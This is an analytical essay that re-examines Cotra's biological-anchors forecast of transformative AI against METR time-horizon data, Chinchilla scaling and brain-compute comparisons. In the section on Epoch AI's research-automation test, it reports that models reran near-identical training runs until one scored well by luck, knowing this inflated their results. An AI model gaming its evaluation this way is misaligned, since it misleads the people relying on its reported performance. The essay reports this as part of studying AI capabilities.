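The efficient-markets argument also still applies to runs somewhat larger than Grok 4's. In 2020, Cotra discounted runs up to 10,000 times larger than AlphaStar's because companies could have afforded them. Her discount ended at $30 billion, which is only 60 times the roughly $500 million it cost to train Grok 4. A discount that tapers off between Grok 4's level and 60 times that level leaves 1.5% for the lifetime hypothesis and 15% for the short horizon.

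But investors' behaviour no longer counts against the low bands as it did in 2020. Cotra argued then that investors would value AI much more highly if the lifetime hypothesis were right, and AI investment is now large enough to show up in US growth figures. Investors may be wrong, and they can make money from AI without expecting a transformation.

For now, the best reason to make a smaller update than the one in the table is that too little time has passed. This reason will weaken even if nobody trains a larger model. The two to five years after Grok 4's release end between mid-2027 and mid-2030, and if growth is still ordinary by then, the full update will be much easier to justify.

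## Do recent capabilities favour the short-horizon hypothesis?

Recent capabilities favour the short horizon over the medium and long ones, at least for work that a computer can check. By November 2026 the best public models could do software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, although most of their training had consisted of predicting the next word. This evidence is weaker for open-ended research and supports few conclusions about skills that take months to learn. But the absence of an economic transformation slightly lowers the short horizon's weight.

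### Three scenarios for long tasks

Cotra's three neural network hypotheses differ only in effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to produce each learning signal. So the disagreement is about whether a model can learn long tasks mainly by training on short ones.

Short-horizon training might take most of the compute. A model would learn most of what it needs by predicting text, then learn to apply that knowledge over hours or days from a fairly small number of longer examples. If so, models should get steadily better at long tasks even though little of their training involves such tasks.

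Alternatively, long-horizon training might account for most of the compute, because some skills, such as Cotra's main candidate, the ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, can only be learned from many long examples. Models would then do well on short tasks but stall on longer ones until developers trained them on tasks of similar length.

A model might also need training at every timescale, but less of it at the longer ones. The effective horizon then depends on how quickly the need falls. In Cotra's simple model, each timescale takes a fixed share of the data left over by the shorter ones. If the share is 90%, each timescale has a tenth as many data points as the one below it, but each data point is ten times longer. Every timescale then takes about the same amount of compute, and the effective horizon is about nine seconds. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is fifteen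 minutes, and more than half the compute goes to the longest timescale, 32 years.

A slow decline of this kind is hard to detect with tasks that last a day or less, because nearly all the extra compute is needed at longer timescales.

### Two different horizons

The main evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its task time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

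METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks and estimates how long a person would need for the others. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Task time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while effective horizon length describes how long feedback took to arrive during its training. In next-word prediction, feedback arrives in less than a subjective second. If a model trained only on next-word prediction could write a program that takes a programmer four hours, its task time horizon would be four hours and its effective horizon length would still be under a second.

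A time horizon also does not show how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also does not treat work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task.

| Model | Released | Task time horizon | Confidence interval |
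|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The others come from METR's January release, before METR corrected a small error in its method in March. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

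### How much of the training was long?

GPT-5's task time horizon is about sixty times GPT-4's, but GPT-5 used only about 2.4 times as much training compute. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because better algorithms could account for the rest of the improvement. The number of long examples a model could have been trained on is more informative.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or training data, so this estimate uses Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Reading them would take about 3.3 trillion subjective seconds, or more than 100,000 years. If a developer added reinforcement learning worth 30% of that, the top of Epoch AI's range for early reasoning models, and spent all of it on attempts lasting 3.6 subjective hours, the model could make about 80 million attempts. The number would be lower after counting the compute needed to generate them. By Cotra's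 formula, a model of that size needs about 3 trillion data points. If each one had to last for hours, as in the medium-horizon case, the developer would need about 40,000 times as many attempts.

The models in METR's table therefore cannot have learned mainly from hours-long examples. This is good evidence that training on short software tasks carries over to long ones. The evidence is weaker for a transformative model, which would need skills that METR doesn't measure.

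Longer-horizon training still seems to matter a lot. On the same tasks, METR measured a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and about 2 hours for the reasoning model o3. OpenAI seems to have built o3 on a base model much like GPT-4o's, so most of this 24-fold gain probably came from post-training with reinforcement learning, a comparatively small addition to the next-word prediction used in pretraining.

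Leading developers reveal little about how long their reinforcement learning tasks are. Some may already be too long to count as short-horizon by Cotra's definition. At three or four words per subjective second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens lasts about 36 minutes, and one of 100,000 tokens lasts about six hours. If the only reward comes at the end, both fall in her medium-horizon category.

The effective horizon is an average over data points, so the share of training experience that comes from long attempts matters more than how long those attempts are. If the rest of training has a one-second horizon, getting half of all experience from very long attempts raises the average only to two seconds. Long attempts would have to make up about 97% of the experience to raise it to 32 seconds, the short-horizon median, and 99.9% to move it out of the short-horizon category.

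*METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that task horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending and developers can no longer increase it so cheaply. Reinforcement learning's share was still modest in early 2026, according to the article. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November still works out at tenfold a year.

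A slowdown at that point would be evidence for longer horizons, because it would suggest that skill at long tasks depends on how much training on such tasks a developer can afford.

### Is the "seconds" anchor ruled out?

In February 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that METR's results count against the short horizon. He wrote that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were close to handling day-long ones, but were not yet AGI, so the "seconds" anchor was ruled out.

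Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis is about how soon feedback arrives during training. Alexander confuses this with a different horizon by treating each anchor as a claim about how far ahead an AGI must be able to plan. If the hypothesis said that planning a few seconds ahead was enough, existing models would refute it. But Cotra's hypothesis predicts that training with feedback within seconds or minutes can produce a model that can do much longer tasks, which is roughly what has happened. METR's results would have counted against it if models had mastered tasks lasting seconds and then stopped improving.

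The lack of AGI is some evidence against the hypothesis, but only to the extent that developers have used the compute it implies is necessary. The largest training run of 2025 probably used between a hundredth and a tenth of the hypothesis's median estimate.

Alexander's argument against an anchor of years is better. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and he asks whether the average employee even stays at an AI lab for more than a year. A chain of people who each work for a few months can produce valuable research, so a chain of models might too.

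Alexander also reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need a task horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. If the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working month in nine or ten months. He warns, though, that the horizon needed in practice could be very different on METR's scale.

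### How reliable are METR's measurements?

The longest horizons are the least certain. The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

Cotra's forecasts show how noisy the numbers are. In January 2026 she predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of around 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 27-hour figure in November is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

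Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

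Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal ratios on METR's scale do not represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of o3's 24-fold lead over GPT-4o falls in the easier range below 30 minutes, so that ratio overstates what reinforcement learning added. The rise from one hour to 27 hours is entirely in the harder range.

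None of these corrections is large enough to reduce a time horizon of a day to a few minutes. A more serious concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work.

METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and the model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers checked 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. The model often got the main function right but left other problems that automatic tests missed. A newer model would presumably do better, but METR's standard tasks still rely on automatic scoring.

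Data from inside AI companies shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, and the internal tasks are different. Still, a gap this large suggests that a day-long horizon on clean tasks could mean an hour or less on messy ones.

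According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are how long the agents worked, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's, which are how long a person would take.

### The case for longer horizons

The strongest evidence for longer horizons comes from tasks whose answers can't be judged quickly. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, offers an explanation: reinforcement learning works well in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder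 to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

This is close to what Cotra expected if long-horizon training dominates. Someone who picks research projects may wait months to learn whether a choice was good, so a model trained on quick feedback has few chances to learn to pick projects well.

Epoch AI tested two models on a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a technique for improving language models after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper that introduced this method.

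GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Its improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and their recorded reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results.

Owen and Bye then tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments.

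These later results make the experiment harder to interpret. If the models' only weakness were poor research judgement caused by slow feedback, knowing the answer should have helped them much more than it did. They also struggled to carry out a known idea, which is an engineering problem with fairly quick feedback. Seeking lucky scores looks like a habit a model might learn from automatic rewards. Longer training tasks might not fix this, because a model can exploit a bad scoring rule on long tasks too.

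One project is also a small sample, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Other evidence points to quick improvement on less tidy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial by one of Epoch AI's researchers, AI had failed every task.

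AI may also greatly speed up research without being able to run a project alone. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's contribution probably explains most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

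This weakens the idea that AI must master months-long work before it can have a large effect on AI research. It doesn't refute the case for longer horizons, since people still chose the projects.

### Why Cotra moved towards short horizons

Cotra had already moved in this direction by 2022. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and estimated a 50% chance by 2040.

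Ajeya Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 mainly because she lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning work, because the resulting models could then automate the rest of science. Programming suits short-horizon training because models can learn from a huge amount of public code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment.

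The lower bar made efficient learning less important. Cotra now thought that models without this ability could speed up AI research before efficient learners arrived. She also gave significant weight to a version of the short-horizon hypothesis in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. The effective horizon in this version is about one second instead of 32, and dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is only two or three times Grok 4's 2020-equivalent compute if algorithms improved threefold a year.

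Cotra's shift toward the short-horizon hypothesis supports the original hypothesis less than it might seem, because it came mainly from a change in her view of what a transformative model must be able to do. She wrote in 2022 that she had seen little evidence that training a model to learn efficiently would take less compute than she had thought. Someone who keeps the 2020 definition of a transformative model therefore has less reason to make the same shift.

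By the time of *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Ajeya Cotra described language models trained on short horizons, plus some tinkering, as more like "the default" than one of several possibilities. But she still thought models were poor at learning from what they read while working, and too prone to fail on unusual or hostile inputs. She expected developers to need larger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did.

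### Kokotajlo's lower estimate

In the same dialogue, Kokotajlo put the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did. He gave less weight to the comparison with the brain, and he expected that a lot of short-horizon training with a "cherry on top" of long-horizon training would work, perhaps after a few years of tinkering.

His example combined 100 trillion data points of next-moment prediction with at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each prediction covers one second, both parts contain 10^14 seconds of experience, so the long tasks take half the compute. The average horizon is still two seconds, because there are a million short data points for every long one. At Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the total is 2 × 10^30 FLOP, a fifth of her short-horizon median.

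The record since then fits this picture better than it fits training on short tasks alone. Developers first trained models on a large amount of text prediction, then added a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, and the resulting models could handle much longer tasks. In the dialogue, Cotra counted Kokotajlo among the few people whose 2020 views had been more accurate than hers about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast progress would be.

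Evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis would not by itself show that Kokotajlo's dates were right. His median estimate for automating 99% of remote jobs was four years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Kokotajlo conceded that he had underestimated how much practical work companies would have to do and how slow they would be to do it. Erdil expected AI to have lasting weaknesses, particularly in applying skills learned in one area to another. All three agreed that a large improvement in applying skills across areas would make them expect transformative AI substantially sooner.

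### The genome and evolution hypotheses

METR's results count against the literal version of the genome hypothesis, in which each learning signal takes one to 32 subjective years. Models have learned to do day-long software tasks without learning signals anywhere near that long.

Cotra's looser reading, in which the genome only indicates how little long-horizon training an ordinary network needs, holds up better. It resembles Kokotajlo's proposal. The genome has about 750 million bytes and he allowed for up to 100 million long tasks, so their numbers of long data points differ by less than a factor of eight. The lengths differ much more, since his tasks last 12 days and the genome hypothesis assumes about five years, some 160 times longer. This explains most of the gap between his 2 × 10^30 FLOP and the genome hypothesis's 10^33.

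The evolution hypothesis also loses a little support, since developers have used a tiny fraction of the compute it assumes to train models that can do day-long software tasks. But success at software tasks can't show that methods using less compute will work for everything else a transformative model must do.

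## What does the size of recent models say about the comparison with the brain?

Recent models are far smaller than the transformative model assumed in the neural network hypotheses. Cotra expected such a model to do about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Large models with published designs do between 3 × 10^11 and 4 × 10^12 FLOP, thousands to tens of thousands of times less. Training on far more data than any person could take in makes up for this. Their abilities suggest that a transformative model might be much smaller than a brain, but nobody has built such a model.

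### The size of disclosed models

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, so it does about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At a human reading speed of roughly 4.7 tokens a second, the model does 3.8 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, about 1/2,600 of Cotra's figure.

Two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have more parameters than Llama but use less compute per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network.

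| Model | Parameters | Used per token | FLOP per subjective second | Training tokens | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.6 × 10^12 | 0.3 trillion | 6,000× |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^12 | 15.6 trillion | 2,600× |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 | 14.8 trillion | 29,000× |
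| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^11 | 15.5 trillion | 33,000× |

Cotra mentioned an early mixture-of-experts model, Google's GShard, but she expected developers to increase the computation per parameter rather than reduce it, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. Her central figures imply about 33 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 9, and Kimi K2 uses 0.3.

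The gap between recent models and the brain looks much smaller in parameters than in computation. Kimi K2 has about 1/300 of the parameters Cotra assumed. At reading speed, it uses each parameter about once every seven seconds on average, which is within her range for how often a synapse fires.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models, but training compute limits how large they can be. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on that token. If Grok 4 had been as large as Cotra assumed, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have been enough to train it on only 17 human lifetimes of reading, compared with about a hundred for GPT-3.

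### How certain is the gap?

The estimate for the brain is much less certain than the figures for the models. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy considered four methods and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it put the brain between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. A brain at the low end of that range does less than three times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, while one at the high end does 26,000 times as much.

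Long reasoning also narrows the gap. A subjective second measures how much text a model processes, not how long a person would need for the same task. Suppose a reasoning model of Kimi K2's size writes 5,000 tokens to answer a question that takes a person ten seconds. The model uses about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, while a brain at Carlsmith's central estimate uses 10^16 in those ten seconds. The brain therefore uses about 30 times as much computation to answer the question, compared with 3,300 times as much per subjective second.

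Comparisons with animals are harder to interpret. Cotra estimates that a mouse's brain performs about 10^12 FLOP per second, so Llama 3.1 405B uses about as much computation as four mouse brains, and Kimi K2 about a third as much as one. Both models can write working programs. But a mouse uses much of its brain to see, smell and move, so the comparison doesn't show that models use computation more efficiently in general.

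### Cotra's conditions for the lifetime hypothesis

In 2020 Cotra described the kind of small model that could make the lifetime hypothesis true. It would run at about 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, have a similar number of parameters, and have a short horizon, needing only 1 to 10 subjective seconds per data point. She thought it quite unlikely that a model this small would be enough, because human designs would then have to be much more efficient than brains. She thought the short horizon was only somewhat unlikely.

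Today's models roughly fit this description. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are within the size range, and Llama 3.1 405B is about four times its upper limit. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, or about every 0.2 subjective seconds. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks would have to make up most of the training experience to raise the average time between feedback above ten seconds.

But Cotra's conditions concern what is enough for a transformative model, and GPT-3 was already this small when she wrote. Such models have since improved. Kimi K2 is far more capable than GPT-3, though it does less than a fifth as much computation per token. The best public models, whose sizes are unknown, can do software tasks that take people more than a day. None has been transformative, so the main condition remains unproven.

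Llama 3.1 405B is close to a direct test of the simplest version of the comparison with the brain, because Meta trained it on almost exactly the amount of data that Cotra's formula calls for with a one-second horizon. The model was useful but not transformative. A small model might still be transformative with more or better data, or with better training methods.

If a transformative model could be 100 times smaller than Cotra assumed, it would also need less data, and each neural network median would fall by a factor of about 4,000. The medium-horizon median would drop from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP, just below the current short-horizon median.

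However, using recent models to justify such a reduction would partly double-count algorithmic progress. Small models are more capable than they were in 2020 partly because algorithms have improved, and their 2020-equivalent compute already accounts for this. Justifying a full reduction would require evidence that small models could have been enough with 2020 methods.

### The Chinchilla result

Cotra thought the lifetime hypothesis could also hold if a brain-sized model learned from far less data than the trends suggested. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper was evidence against this, since it showed that the large models of the time needed more data than they were trained on.

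Cotra based her data estimate largely on 2020 recommendations that DeepMind later corrected. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found that the best balance was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat their earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

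Their equation for a model's error in predicting text shows why the balance matters:

**loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b**

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More data can only partly make up for a small model, because it shrinks the last term but not the error due to the model's size.

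For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, Cotra's formula calls for about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs 6 × 10^15 tokens. The usual formula for training compute then gives:

**6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP**

This matches the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP, but partly by coincidence. Cotra's median assumes feedback about every 32 subjective seconds, while a language model gets it several times a second. With a one-second horizon, her median would be only 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a brain-sized language model needs about 35 times that much compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that is 90 times Grok 4's 2020-equivalent compute.

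Finding the data might be harder than paying for the compute. Six quadrillion tokens is almost 400 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a person would need more than a million 32-year lifetimes to read them. The public web probably contains less text than that, so a developer would need other sources, such as video, synthetic data or simulated tasks.

The Chinchilla result made training more efficient, yet it raises the estimate because Cotra's method fixes the size of the model first and then works out how much data it needs. The result is a reason to question that fixed size, since a smaller model trained on more data can do better for the same compute.

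An animal can't spend a thousand lifetimes learning before it grows up, so natural selection would have favoured large brains that learn quickly. Developers can instead train a smaller model on more data, because data is easy to copy, and smaller models also cost less to run. Many developers now use well over 20 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 per parameter, and Kimi K2 on about 480 for each parameter it uses per token. The size of the brain may therefore be a poor guide to the size of a model with similar abilities.

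The ratio also gives a rough upper limit on the size of some closed models. Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 20 or more tokens per parameter, such a model can use at most about 900 billion parameters per token, or 9 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. That is still less than a thousandth of Cotra's assumption.

### The penalty for machine inefficiency

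Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per subjective second includes a penalty for machine inefficiency. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects to how she chose that penalty. He says she estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they show little about the algorithms of 2020.

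The penalty Cotra actually applied was only one order of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, she combined the comparisons between technologies with comparisons between AI systems and animals, such as the one between DeepMind's StarCraft program and a honeybee. The figure of 2.5 probably comes from the technology comparisons alone.

A tenfold change in model size changes training compute about sixtyfold, so a penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude would have made the neural network medians about 500 times higher. With no penalty, the short-horizon median would be about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP that Grok 4 reaches if algorithms improved threefold a year.

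Schneider-Joseph is right about the technology comparisons. Many of them also measure energy, which is the wrong quantity. A chip may use more electricity per operation than a brain, but that doesn't mean an algorithm running on it needs more operations.

His objection applies less to the animal comparisons, which did involve AI systems of the time. But those comparisons depend on impressions of how clever a program or an insect is. Alexander wrote that he had "no idea" what it meant for the StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a bee.

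The objection also makes it less clear when to start counting algorithmic progress. Cotra's bands are meant to describe 2020 algorithms, but a penalty that would have been the same in 2000 or 2040 isn't tied to any year. If the bands instead describe 2018 algorithms, two more years of progress at threefold per year would raise every model's converted compute ninefold. There is still some basis for using 2020, because Cotra took her estimates of data requirements from experiments published around then.

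The penalty can explain only a small part of why Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten estimates the error at about twenty years and attributes it mainly to the slow algorithmic progress she assumed. Her numbers imply that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, so growth by a factor of 60 takes a little over three years. It would take somewhat longer after 2025, when she expected spending to grow more slowly.

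### Learning from less data

Brains learn much better from limited experience than today's models do. Llama 3.1 405B does about 1/260 as much computation per subjective second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but Meta trained it on about 3,300 lifetimes of nonstop reading. Training takes three times as much compute as reading alone, so the model's total training compute was 38 times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by age 32.

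This suggests that the penalty for learning should be larger than the penalty for running a model. Cotra did use a larger penalty, three orders of magnitude, for the lifetime hypothesis. Nothing so far suggests that it was too large, since Grok 4's raw training compute was 500 times that of a human lifetime and the model was not transformative.

Games show the same difference. AlphaStar needed thousands of lifetimes of practice, while professional players, as Cotra notes, typically train for a few years. For language, counting only words exaggerates the gap, because children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. But children born blind or deaf miss much of this input and can still grow up with normal intelligence.

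Poor data efficiency matters less for tasks that have plenty of training examples. A developer pays once for thousands of lifetimes of training, and every copy of the model can then use what it learned. This may be why models far smaller than a brain have done so well at programming.

The ability to learn from few examples matters more for the unfamiliar jobs and new fields of science that Cotra expected a transformative model to master, because data on them is scarce. She pointed out that GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every topic than any human had read, but was much less useful than a person in nearly all language-based jobs. Newer models can pick up information from long prompts without further training, which may reduce the amount of new data they need.

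Larger networks generally learn more from each example. A model that learns new work as quickly as a person might therefore need to be closer to the size of a brain, even if a much smaller one can do work after seeing millions of examples of it.

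## Can capability at a given compute test the hypotheses?

Capability at a given compute can test the hypotheses only weakly. Each hypothesis predicts how much compute would be enough to train a transformative model, but almost nothing about what a model trained with a thousandth of that compute can do. So it is hard to count a model that finishes a day's programming as evidence for or against any hypothesis without guessing how far the model is from being transformative. Better algorithms make this harder, because a surprisingly capable model might mean that the compute requirement is low or that algorithms have improved quickly.

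### What the hypotheses predict about weaker models

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), published a month before GPT-4 came out, Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that forecasts tied to biological milestones usually cover only human-level AI and skip the stages before it. This makes it hard to back-test the forecasts, or check whether the same method would have predicted past results. They also pointed out that Cotra's combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

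Their own method predicts, for any level of compute, how much text an expert would have to read to tell reliably whether a model or a person wrote it. The gap between a model's loss and the best possible loss measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. Suppose the gap is 0.1, in units of natural logarithms. An ideal judge who starts undecided needs about 2.2 units of evidence, or roughly 20 tokens, to become 90% confident. If people pick up evidence 50 times more slowly, they need about a thousand tokens.

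Researchers could check such predictions on existing models by measuring how much text people need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's, and Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments of this kind. But the results would test their method, not Cotra's. Their method also gives only a rough upper limit on the compute required, since a model can be very good at a task without resembling a person.

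Cotra made some predictions about weaker models, but they are the same under every hypothesis. In July 2020 she described how developers might build a useful programming model by training it to predict the code people type next, then adding reinforcement learning with rewards for code that runs, passes tests and satisfies human reviewers. Developers have since done much the same. She expected this to work even if transformative AI needed feedback over years, so the success of coding models doesn't count against the long-horizon hypothesis. She also said short-horizon models could automate or speed up at least 5% of valuable work but gave no maximum, so it is unclear how much automation would count against that hypothesis.

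### The comparison with bees and mice

The exception is Cotra's rough comparison of 2020 models with bees and mice. If computing power is a fair guide to ability, a model that does as much computation as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee. She claimed that computer vision models matched bees on visual tasks with a similar amount of compute.

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this claim against published experiments. In the bee experiment, each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The bees first learned to pick an exact match. In the final test, they had to pick a new picture from the same category as the sample, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

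Shor compared the bees with a vision model that sorted small images into five categories after seeing one example of each. She estimated that the bees' score of 60% was equivalent to about 55% with five categories, while the model scored 72.8%. She still judged the two roughly comparable, partly because the bees saw their pictures at about 20 by 20 pixels and two of their four categories looked very similar. The bees needed far fewer practice tasks than the model. The model seemed to need less computation, though she was not confident of this.

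She concluded that the evidence broadly supported Cotra's framework, and became slightly more inclined to think that a transformative model could use less compute than a human brain. A commenter on her post about the work, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, thought the comparison favoured the machine and guessed that a transformative model would use about 20 times less.

Comparing bees with machines tests only one input to Cotra's formula, the computation a model does while running. Another commenter objected that most of the compute goes into training. The neural network and genome hypotheses all share the input being tested, so even a perfect match would not favour one of them over the others.

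Mice are harder to use, because there is hardly any task that both a mouse and a language model can attempt.

### Low requirements or fast algorithms?

A training run produces a transformative model, on Cotra's account, if:

**training compute × gain from better algorithms ≥ requirement with 2020 algorithms**

Training compute is the only one of these quantities that outsiders can estimate without looking at what models can do. If a developer trained a transformative model in mid-2028 with 10^28 FLOP, everyone could agree on the compute and the date and still disagree about which hypothesis was right.

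| Gain per year since 2020 | Gain over eight years | Implied requirement | Nearest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 256× | 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP | Short horizon |
| 3× | 6,600× | 6.6 × 10^31 FLOP | Short horizon |
| 6× | 1.7 million× | 1.7 × 10^34 FLOP | Medium horizon |
| 10× | 100 million× | 10^36 FLOP | Medium horizon |

These are upper limits, since the developer might have used more compute than necessary. But the implied requirement differs by a factor of about 260 between threefold and sixfold annual progress, and both rates are consistent with the measurements so far.

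Until somebody trains a transformative model, it is also unknown how much more 2020-equivalent compute the best models of 2026 would need to become transformative. They might need ten times more or a million times more, and their scores alone aren't enough to tell.

### What the late forecast shows

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Many forecasters now think this is about twenty years too late. They may be right, but nobody has built transformative AI yet, so their estimate of her error depends on their own forecasts.

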